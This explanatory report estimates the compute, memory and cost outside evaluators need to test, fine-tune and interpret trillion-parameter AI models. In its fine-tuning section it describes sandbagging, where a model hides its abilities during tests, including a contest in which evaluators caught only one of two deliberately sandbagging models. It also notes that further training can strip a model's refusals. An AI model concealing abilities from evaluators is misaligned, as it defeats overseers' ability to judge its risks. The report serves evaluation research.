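# The compute outside evaluators need to fine-tune and interpret frontier AI models

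## What outside evaluators do and how compute is counted

Outside evaluation is the testing of an AI model by people or organisations independent of its developer, such as university groups, nonprofits, specialist firms and government institutes. Outside evaluators can learn a good deal by sending a model questions and reading the answers, but the model may have a dangerous skill that ordinary questions do not bring out, or give an answer for reasons that the answer does not reveal. To detect either, evaluators may have to retrain the model, record its internal workings or run it tens of thousands of times. Each of these takes specialised chips, and the large developers have far more of them than anyone who tests their products. The question is which tests outside evaluators can run with the chips they have on a frontier-scale model, meaning one about as large as the strongest of its time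 (today a trillion parameters or more).

### Three jobs

The simplest of the compute-heavy jobs is the large experiment, in which the evaluator runs the unmodified model on many tasks, with many attempts at each and many variations of the wording or the tools. One reason to do this is to detect rare behaviour. An evaluator needs about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of something that happens in one run out of 10,000. If each run produces 30,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), the experiment produces 900 million tokens.

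Evaluators fine-tune a finished model, meaning they train it further, to find skills that ordinary tests can miss. A model can fail a test because its developer trained it to refuse or because the task comes in an unfamiliar form, and such a failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the skill. Getting a model to show the most it can do is called elicitation, and fine-tuning is its strongest form. Fine-tuning also reproduces a real threat, because anyone who has the model's parameters can train away its refusals.

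An evaluator may also want to examine a model's activations, the long lists of intermediate numbers it computes while reading or writing. These are hard to interpret in raw form, so researchers train a separate network, called a sparse dictionary, to rewrite them as a sum of a few features from a large set. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. With a good dictionary, an evaluator could check, for example, whether a model that behaved well in a test had recognised that it was being tested.

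### Tokens, parameters and layers

A token is on average about three-quarters of an English word. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, whose length is called the model's width. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies it by large tables of numbers called matrices. The numbers in these matrices are the model's parameters, or weights, and training means adjusting them.

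Most of today's largest models use only a small share of their parameters for any one token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer holds many blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The parameters that a token passes through are called active parameters. Kimi K2, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, according to its model card, *Kimi K2 Base*. It has 61 layers and a width of 7,168. All but one of the layers contain 384 experts, and in each of those layers a token uses eight of them plus one expert that all tokens share.

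A reader can check the total with a formula that Epoch AI, a group that researches trends in AI, applied to DeepSeek-V3, a similar model. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 entries, or 44 million parameters in total. With 384 experts in each of 60 layers, the experts contain 1.01 trillion parameters, nearly the whole model. Each token uses nine experts per layer, or about 24 billion parameters across the 60 layers. The remaining 8 billion or so active parameters are mostly in attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier text.

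### Counting the arithmetic

Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For each weight in a matrix, the chip performs two of these operations, multiplying the weight by an incoming number and adding the product to a running total. Running a model therefore takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token.

Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as reading it. Once the model has processed the token, the training software works back through the layers, computing at each matrix how the error would change with the weights and with the matrix's inputs. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains that each of these two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Together with the forward pass, they bring the total to about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. For a model with Kimi K2's dimensions, reading one token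 takes 64 billion FLOP and training on it takes 192 billion.

The two rules appear in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, used them but counted only active parameters. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with scale, still uses the factor of 6. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, is the best source for a count of every operation.

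The rules leave out the part of attention whose compute grows with the length of the text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* puts this extra compute, for running a model, at 2 × layers × text length × width per token. With Kimi K2's dimensions and a text of 8,000 tokens, that is 7 billion FLOP per token, an addition of 11%, which a rough estimate can ignore. At 128,000 tokens, the longest text the model accepts, it is 112 billion, and the true total is nearly three times what the rule gives.

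Generating a token can take more compute than reading one. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 share a design called multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by storing the earlier text in compressed form but requires more arithmetic when the model generates new tokens. Epoch AI found that attention in DeepSeek-V3 takes as much compute as the rest of the model once about 5,000 tokens precede the new one. It therefore counted 4 FLOP per active parameter, instead of 2, for each token generated in texts of about 4,000 tokens. An evaluator who lets a model work for hours on a software task should plan for well more compute than the 2 FLOP rule predicts.

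### From arithmetic to chip-hours

This report uses the speed of NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip, to convert FLOP into machine time. NVIDIA lists a top speed of 1,979 teraFLOP (trillion FLOP) per second for 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. That figure assumes matrices in which half the entries are zero in a regular pattern, so that the chip can skip them. For ordinary matrices, the peak is 989 teraFLOP per second.

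Real jobs fall short of the peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The share they do achieve is the utilisation. With a utilisation of 50%, one hour on one H100 yields

989 trillion × 0.5 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.8e18 FLOP,

or 1.8 billion billion (the "e18" means "times ten to the power of 18"). This is the H100-hour, the unit of all the estimates that follow. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, writes the same relation as an equation: 6 × parameters × training tokens equals the number of chips, times the speed each one really achieves, times the duration.

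The assumed 50% utilisation is optimistic for mixture-of-experts models, judging by DeepSeek-V3, whose developer published both the amount of training text and the machine time. The model has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the 6 FLOP rule makes 3.3e24 FLOP, or 1.8 million H100-hours. The real run took 2.66 million hours on H800s, a variant of the H100 with slower links between chips. That is about 45% more time than the conversion gives, even though the developer did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, at which these chips are twice as fast. Epoch AI put the utilisation at about 23% of the 8-bit peak. At 25% utilisation, every figure in H100-hours would double.

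Even with that correction, testing a model takes far less compute than training one, which is why outsiders can hope to do serious work on models they could never have built. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which by the same method comes to about 1.65 million H100-hours, or nearly twelve years on 16 chips. Running the finished model over a billion tokens of text takes about 36 H100-hours, or a little over two hours on the same 16 chips.

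### Two example models

All later estimates use two example models. The open reference model has 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, with 61 layers and a width of 7,168. These are the rounded figures on Kimi K2's model card. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives 1.04 trillion and 32.6 billion, a difference too small to matter here. Developers still release open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, at this size. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, has the same dimensions (NVIDIA, *Kimi-K2.6*, 2026), and Mistral released the weights of its 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026 (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026).

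It is no longer the largest size, however. At least three open-weight models of 2026 exceed it:

- DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and 49 billion active ones according to the model card from DeepSeek. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, counts 61 layers and notes that the card of the August release gives the total as 1.7 trillion.
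- Qwen3.8, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active, and a width of 8,192, according to Qwen, the team that built it.
- Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and 104 billion active ones, with the same width as Kimi K2, according to its card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The company published the weights on 27 July, as Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported.

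The developers of the leading closed models release neither the parameters nor the models' sizes. The larger hypothetical model represents these models, with an assumed 5 trillion parameters (300 billion active), 100 layers and a width of 16,384. It has almost twice as many total parameters as Kimi K3 and almost three times as many active ones. The real models could be much larger or smaller.

The table compares the models. The hours are estimates based on the 2 and 6 FLOP rules at 1.8e18 FLOP per H100-hour, and they exclude the extra compute that long texts require.

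| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Layers | H100-hours to run it over a billion tokens | H100-hours to train it on a billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open reference model (Kimi K2) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 61 | 36 | 107 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 61 | 54 | 163 |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 92 | 106 | 317 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 93 | 116 | 347 |
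| Larger hypothetical model | 5 trillion | 300 billion | 100 | 333 | 1,000 |

The arithmetic needed to run a model scales with its active parameters, so Kimi K3 takes more than three times as much compute to run as Kimi K2, although it has fewer than three times as many total parameters.

Open-weight models are close to closed ones in capability, so an evaluator can use them to study abilities that the best closed models had a few months earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about four months. It based this on an index of benchmark results from Epoch AI and on Mozilla's own fit to data on the length of tasks models can complete, which gave 4.4 months. Mozilla advocates open software, but Epoch AI's figure for the lag agrees with Mozilla's. Findings about a particular closed model still require access to that model, which only its developer can grant.

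### Four limits on a job

Arithmetic is only one of the limits on a job, and it is the easiest to work around, because a team with half the chips can usually take twice as long. Other limits may rule out some jobs for a small group with a few dozen chips, even though the figures in the table are low.

Memory is a stricter limit than computing speed, because a group whose chips can't hold a model can't simply run the job for longer. The chips working on a model must together hold all its parameters, including those that a given token does not use. Each parameter takes up two bytes in 16-bit form and one byte in 8-bit form. Moonshot AI distributes Kimi K2 in an 8-bit format, so its weights fill about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 640, and a group with only one such server would need workarounds that slow the job drastically. Fine-tuning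 all of a model's parameters takes several times more memory than holding them, because the training software stores extra numbers for each parameter it changes.

Storage and data transfer also limit evaluators. The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*) and take about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second. Activations for one token at one layer of the open reference model take up 14 kilobytes in 16-bit form, several thousand times as much space as the token itself.

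Data must also move between chips while a job runs. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts sit on different chips, and each token's data must reach the experts the router picks, in layer after layer. DeepSeek-V3's router picks eight. Epoch AI estimated this traffic at 1e20 bytes for DeepSeek-V3's training. Over the network between servers alone, it would have taken more than 11 days of a 55-day run. That figure covers only sending data to the experts in the forward pass. With the return trips and the backward pass included, communication could have taken longer than the entire run.

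DeepSeek's engineers avoided this by having chips calculate while data was in transit and by tuning the training so that a token's experts tended to be close together, where the links are faster. Engineering time is the fourth limit, and extra chips do little to relieve it. An outside team can reuse some existing work, since Moonshot AI released three pieces of its training infrastructure along with Kimi K3's weights, as Lv noted. The team still needs people who can make such software run on its own machines, which may differ a good deal from the developer's.

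## Loading a frontier-scale model and running large experiments on it

### The memory floor

The number of chips an evaluator needs just to load a model depends on the model's total number of parameters and how many bits each one takes up. Developers often release smaller versions with each weight rounded from 16 bits to 8 or 4. The table gives the size of the weights and the minimum number of 80-gigabyte chips that can hold them.

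| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open reference model | 2 terabytes, 25 chips | 1 terabyte, 13 chips | 0.5 terabytes, 7 chips |
| Larger hypothetical model | 10 terabytes, 125 chips | 5 terabytes, 63 chips | 2.5 terabytes, 32 chips |

Real deployments need more. The *moonshotai/Kimi-K2 Usage Guide* from vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, gives 16 chips of this size as the minimum for the 8-bit version with texts of 128,000 tokens.

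The 4-bit version doesn't quite fit on an ordinary eight-chip H100 server. The file is larger than half a terabyte because it includes scaling factors for the rounded weights and keeps some parts of the model at higher precision. *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer, puts the file at 594 gigabytes and the memory needed to run it at about 640, which is all the memory the H100 server has. The smallest setup in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* is therefore eight H200s, a version of the H100 with 141 gigabytes per chip.

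Kimi K3 does not fit on eight H200s, even though most of its weights are stored at 4 bits. The official instructions call for newer chips, but the cloud company Hyperstack ran it in July 2026 on four servers with 32 H100s in total. Hyperstack rents out the four servers for a combined $64 an hour. An evaluator who rounds a model's weights further than its developer did is testing a slightly different model, because rounding can change how a model behaves.

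Most of the remaining memory goes to the KV cache (for "keys and values"), which stores a record of each earlier token at each layer. Attention must refer back to all of these tokens to write the next one, and the cache saves the chips from recomputing the records each time. The cache grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the cache at 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens in Kimi K2.6, stored at 8 bits. At the same rate, a text of 128,000 tokens takes up 4.5 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s that hold the open reference model at 8 bits have 280 gigabytes left over, enough for at most about 60 such texts. Thirteen chips would have room for eight or nine.

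A model that doesn't fit in one server also needs fast links between servers. One way to divide it is to give every chip a slice of each matrix. The chips must then add up their partial results, typically twice per layer, which makes 122 exchanges for each token the open reference model generates. If each took a tenth of a millisecond, they would add about 12 milliseconds per token. Another way is to spread the experts over the chips. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a deployment on 128 H200s in which engineers had to deal with slow communication between servers and uneven workloads across experts.

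A group with slow links between its servers can put the first half of the model's layers on one server and the second half on another. Only about 14 kilobytes per token then cross the network, but each server is idle part of the time unless the group processes several batches of text at once.

### Prefill and decoding

A model handles a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes all the input tokens in parallel and fills the KV cache. During decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the tokens before it.

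Prefill uses a chip's arithmetic capacity well, and it is the only stage an evaluator needs when recording activations on existing text. Decoding uses much less of that capacity because the chip spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. An H200 fetches 4.8 terabytes per second, according to Discoverer, and does arithmetic as fast as an H100. It could perform about 200 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. When a model with 8-bit weights is generating a single text, the chip performs two operations per byte, or about 1% of its capacity.

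Generating many texts at once raises utilisation, because each fetched weight is used for all of them. About 100 texts would keep the chip busy if the model used all its weights for every token. But in the open reference model, each expert processes only one token in 48 on average, so the number rises to about 5,000. The KV caches of 5,000 texts of 8,000 tokens each would fill 1.4 terabytes, more than the weights. This is one reason companies that serve such models spread them over dozens of chips. A small group has to accept lower utilisation, both in evaluations and when a model generates attempts during reinforcement learning.

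Epoch AI fitted a model of both stages, reading and writing, to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5. The chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed when limited by arithmetic, and about 30% of their peak memory speed when limited by memory. The 50% utilisation assumed for an H100-hour is therefore reasonable for reading but far too high for writing. Text length affects speed even more. Epoch AI estimated that all the NVIDIA Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could together write 20 billion tokens per second for inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for inputs of 128,000.

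### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator tests an agent, meaning a model that works through a task step by step with tools. There are 1,000 tasks, with ten attempts at each and a million tokens per attempt, or 10 billion tokens in all. For the open reference model, the rule of 2 FLOP per active parameter gives

2 × 32 billion × 10 billion = 6.4e20 FLOP ≈ 356 H100-hours,

or 22 hours on 16 chips. The larger hypothetical model would need 6e21 FLOP, or about 3,300 H100-hours. At 8 bits it needs at least 63 chips, and 64 would finish in a little over two days.

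A more careful estimate counts input and output tokens separately. Most of an agent's tokens are input because each step includes the whole history of the session, as SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes. This estimate assumes that 960,000 of every million tokens are input and 40,000 are output, close to the 25-to-1 ratio that Epoch AI uses for one kind of agentic work. Much of the input repeats tokens the model has already processed, and the chips can skip these if the KV cache is still in memory.

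- Reading 9.6 billion input tokens takes 341 H100-hours if the chips process everything afresh and 34 if they can skip 90% of it.
- Writing 400 million output tokens takes 142 H100-hours if decoding achieves 5% of peak speed, an assumed figure.

The total is 176 to 483 H100-hours, and the extra arithmetic for long texts could double it. An evaluator should plan for 200 to 1,000 H100-hours, or half a day to two and a half days on 16 chips, plus any time the chips spend waiting for the agent's tools. Epoch AI's throughput figures support the upper part of this range. They imply that one rack of 72 Blackwell chips would finish the job in just under an hour without skipping any input, equivalent to roughly 650 to 950 H100-hours.

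At Hyperstack's price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $400 to $2,000. Most evaluators instead use an API, which lets them send text to a hosted model and pay by the token. For most closed models, they have no other choice. The next table shows what the same experiment would cost at rates listed in *TraceBench* (2026), from August, and *LongSearchEval* (2026), from October. The table's closed models are no longer their developers' newest. The last column assumes that 90% of the input is billed at the provider's lower rate for repeated (cached) input, and excludes any cache storage fee.

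| Model | Price per million tokens, input / repeated input / output | Cost, all input at full price | Cost, 90% of input at the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $1.32 / not listed / $3.96 | $14,300 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2 / $0.20 / $12 | $24,000 | $8,400 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | $2.50 / not listed / $7.50 | $27,000 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5 / $0.50 / $25 | $58,000 | $19,100 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 / $0.50 / $30 | $60,000 | $21,100 |

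An evaluator can't count on the prices in the last column, because cache use varies widely. In the agent runs of *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), providers served from 36% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 92% (a small DeepSeek model) of input from their caches. Running an open-weight model on rented chips looks much cheaper than any of these prices, but only for a team that can set up the software and keep the chips busy.

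### How the budget changes the score

A million tokens per attempt may be too few to evaluate a frontier model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how scores change when models get far more tokens than usual. Most of the team works at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Their main experiment tested six models on five benchmarks. Three of the models were from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. The team added earlier AISI data on hacking tasks, which brought the totals to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

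Every model used the same simple software. When a session grew beyond 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier part and carried on. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Each task had five attempts with feedback after each submission on whether the answer was right, and five without. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the level that published evaluations typically use. Where that level is a range, the gain is measured from the top of the range.

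| Benchmark | Content | Typical budget in tokens | Raised budget in tokens | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | tasks on a computer's command line | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software engineering | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
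| HealthBench | medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The spread of the two large gains across models was nearly as large as the average, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks. The gains on the software benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets are already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for general readers, reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

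The need for large token budgets was clearest in hacking tasks. All ten models tested on a set of 71 short hacking exercises were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. According to AISI, about 8% of the exercises took more than 10 million tokens to solve. In a longer exercise, a simulated attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

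Testing a model at a single token budget can understate its ability because longer tasks take more tokens. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these failures look the same as failures caused by a lack of skill. AISI estimated that the strongest models could complete hacking tasks of about two hours with 80% reliability on a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks of 14 hours on a budget of 50 million.

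The error also grows over time. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gained more from large budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and did so more consistently. An evaluator who keeps the budget fixed from year to year will therefore underestimate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving. AISI's trend for hacking skill is about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

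Some features of the study make its scores higher than they would be in ordinary use. An attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, but real users often have nobody to tell them which one that is. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it. The team also used one general-purpose set-up instead of adapting it to each benchmark, which lowered the scores. Dividing the same token budget among ten shorter attempts raised success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but made little difference on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

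Reporting the score at a budget where it levels off would avoid the problem, but METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that this score isn't well defined if performance never levels off. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of scores against budgets.

Testing one model on the five main benchmarks could take up to 55 billion tokens, given their task counts and limits. For the open reference model, that is about 1,950 H100-hours by the 2 FLOP rule. The actual total was lower because many attempts ended early. If every attempt in the worked example used 50 million tokens, the experiment would take about 17,800 H100-hours, or 46 days on 16 chips. With Claude Opus 4.6, it would cost close to $1 million, even if 90% of the input were billed at the lower rate.

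### What large evaluations have cost

Published evaluations have mostly used far smaller budgets. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. An attempt cost $1.84 on average, and the logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 per attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that the leaderboard's runs on eight benchmarks had by then cost about $46,000, with a median of roughly $800 to test one agent on all eight.

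The cost of running a benchmark varies widely. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, collected costs for many benchmarks. A single run of GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, cost from $7.80 to $2,829, depending on the model and the software around it. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, cost about $9,500 per agent. On five software benchmarks, one pass with a recent model could cost several hundred dollars or more than $2,200, according to *EarlyEval* (2026).

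These prices mostly cover a single attempt at each task, which is weak evidence of how reliable an agent is. According to the Hugging Face article, eight attempts per task would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Using fewer tasks could cut the cost of agent benchmarks only by a factor of 2 to 3.5, by the article's estimate, whereas older benchmarks of short questions can shrink a hundredfold or more and still rank models in nearly the same order.

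Spending more doesn't guarantee a better result, either. One agent in the article scored 28.5% on GAIA for $2,828, while another scored 57.6% for $1,686. An evaluator trying to measure the most a model can do may have to pay to test several set-ups to find a good one.

Using another model to grade answers adds to the cost. *LongSearchEval* budgeted $1,812 for web-search agents, reading 2.8 billion tokens and writing 61 million, and another $1,131 for models to check and grade the results.

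### Falling prices and the newest model

The lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks fell about 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model reached that score for 0.04 cents per question. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 66% per quarter, and the decline slows to 32% per quarter two years later. Roodman (2026), *The plunging price of thought*, gives the full analysis. The figures cover mathematics, science and games of skill, but not long agent tasks.

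Falling prices for a fixed benchmark score do little for an evaluator who must always test the newest model, because the saving comes from switching to a later, cheaper model with the same score, and this evaluator can't switch. Using data from April 2024 to November 2025, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the price of a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, while the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. The cost rose because the best models became larger and reasoned for longer. Across all the models in the data, the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose.

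Scarce chips could add to the cost. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, and expected access to the best models to become more expensive if supply did not keep up. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, well short of the estimated growth in demand.

Evaluators do benefit from falling prices when they are studying a level of ability rather than a particular model. If they can wait a year for a cheaper model that performs equally well, a $20,000 experiment would cost about $1,500 at the 13-fold annual rate of decline. The models they use for grading also get cheaper.

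Falling prices also make expensive tests more informative about misuse. If bringing out a dangerous skill takes $13,000 in tokens today, few people will pay for it, but if prices keep falling at the same rate, in a year it would cost about $1,000. A test with a small budget would miss the skill until many people could afford to use it.

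## Fine-tuning a model to reveal what it can do

### Why prompting can miss an ability

A larger token budget lets a model do more work on a task, but it doesn't help if the model refuses, misunderstands what the evaluator wants or holds back. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an ability that a model exhibits from one that it possesses. A model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt, one that doesn't supply the skill itself, would bring it out. For translation, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to act as a professional translator but couldn't include a dictionary. An evaluator who has tried 50 prompts without success therefore can't conclude that the model lacks the ability, because another reasonable prompt might bring it out.

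Refusal is the simplest case. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on one set of long-form biology questions because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI's researchers trained it further, it scored above human experts on the same set.

Sandbagging, in which a model conceals its true abilities during a test, is harder to notice. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by a team from AISI, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested in a contest whether evaluators could catch it. A red team prepared five models, two of which hid an ability. The other three did not hide any abilities but had distracting quirks, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find the two sandbaggers without training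 any of the models, and classified only one of the five correctly.

Prompting misled the blue team. One of the sandbagging models gained less from the prompts than some non-sandbagging models did, and even unrelated prompts raised the scores of non-sandbagging models.

### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator gives the model tasks paired with good answers, called demonstrations, which may come from human experts or a stronger model. As the model processes an answer, the training software records the probability the model assigned to each token in it. The software then computes the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect those probabilities. A part of the software called the optimiser adjusts every weight slightly to make the answer more likely, and the learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. The software repeats this for one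 batch of examples after another, often going through the whole set several times, and the evaluator keeps the version that does best on tasks outside the training set.

The arithmetic is cheap. Suppose the evaluator has 10,000 demonstrations of 10,000 tokens each, or 100 million tokens. By the 6 FLOP rule, one pass over them with the open reference model takes

6 × 32 billion × 100 million = 1.9e19 FLOP ≈ 11 H100-hours.

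The larger hypothetical model would need 100 H100-hours. Evaluators rarely find good settings on the first try, but 20 runs on the open reference model would take only about 210 H100-hours, or about $430 at $2 per chip-hour.

Memory is the real obstacle. With Adam, the usual optimiser, training every parameter takes about 16 bytes per parameter:

- 2 bytes for the weight in 16-bit form
- 2 bytes for its gradient
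- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight, which can register changes too small for the 16-bit version
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients, which Adam uses to set the size of each step

A model with 1 trillion parameters would need 16 terabytes of memory, or 200 chips of 80 gigabytes, before counting activations. The larger hypothetical model would need 80 terabytes and 1,000 chips. On 200 chips, the 11 H100-hours of arithmetic would take a little over three minutes, which is less time than loading the model, but an evaluator would still have to assemble a cluster worth millions of dollars.

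Engineers can reduce the number of chips by moving some of this data to the servers' ordinary memory, which is slower but much cheaper. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) describes how Applied Compute, a company that sells fine-tuning, trained all 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 this way. The company kept the working weights on the chips and the optimiser's data in ordinary memory, storing the running averages at 16 bits. It also sent the gradients across in pieces, which cut the ordinary memory needed from 12 bytes per parameter to a little over 8. Together with storing activations more compactly, this reduced the number of chips for each copy of the model by about 40%.

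The same approach would leave about 4 terabytes of weights and gradients of the open reference model on the chips. Then 64 H100s would be enough instead of 200, by a rough estimate that allows some room for activations.

The remaining difficulties are in storage and engineering. One saved state of Applied Compute's training run fills 28 terabytes. Saving it would have taken 75 to 90 minutes at the speeds the engineers had seen on shared file systems, so they wrote software that made saving two to four times faster. They also found that, because of Kimi K3's unusual design, the program that generated text during training kept using an outdated copy of some weights, which silently corrupted the model's output. An outside team that missed such a fault could easily conclude that the model lacked an ability.

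### Adapters

Most evaluators can avoid full fine-tuning. The usual alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the model's own weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, the adapter. For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, the model uses

W + (α/r) × B × A,

where B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and α is a fixed scaling factor. The number r, called the rank, is small, so A and B together have far fewer entries than W. B starts out as all zeros, so at first the adapter has no effect on the model.

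In the open reference model, each expert matrix has 7,168 by 2,048 entries, or 14.7 million. A rank-4 adapter adds 4 × (7,168 + 2,048) entries, about 37,000, or 0.25% as many. With adapters on all of the roughly 69,000 expert matrices and somewhat larger ones on the rest of the model, the evaluator trains about 2.6 billion parameters, which take up 42 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. The frozen weights need no memory beyond their own size, which is 1 terabyte at 8 bits per weight or 2 at 16 bits. The job therefore fits on 16 to 32 H100s, depending on the format of the weights and how much text each batch contains.

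Full fine-tuning usually requires about ten times as many chips as running the model, while training an adapter requires only slightly more, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab's account of its experiments with adapters.

Adapters also save about a third of the arithmetic. Full training takes 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token, 2 of which are used to compute the gradients of the weights. Frozen weights need no gradients, so training with adapters skips nearly all of that work. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the experiments, puts the compute at about 67% of full fine-tuning. The 100-million-token example falls from 11 to 7 H100-hours.

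That saving may not make training faster. In *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, Ko (2025) found that adapters did not consistently speed up training across models and set-ups. Adapters add many small matrix multiplications, which large chips perform inefficiently. An evaluator should choose adapters to save memory and not count on a gain in speed.

### When an adapter is as good as full fine-tuning

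An adapter that learned less than full fine-tuning would make a model look less capable than it is. The fullest evidence on whether this happens comes from Thinking Machines Lab, which trained adapters of ranks 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models and tried a range of learning rates for each. On small and medium-sized sets of instructions and worked reasoning, adapters of sufficient rank learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning did and reached the same result. They fell behind when the dataset exceeded their capacity, and in some cases when batches were large.

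Where the adapters were placed mattered more than their size. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did clearly worse than adapters on the other matrices of each layer, even with the same number of trained parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts therefore need adapters too, as assumed above.

In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards for its own attempts, adapters matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to how little information the rewards contain. An attempt marked right or wrong yields at most one bit, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters to store them in.

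Later work mostly supports this. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that adapters are surprisingly competitive in reinforcement learning. In *SRPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for long reasoning tasks, a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on a mathematics competition while using about a third of the memory.

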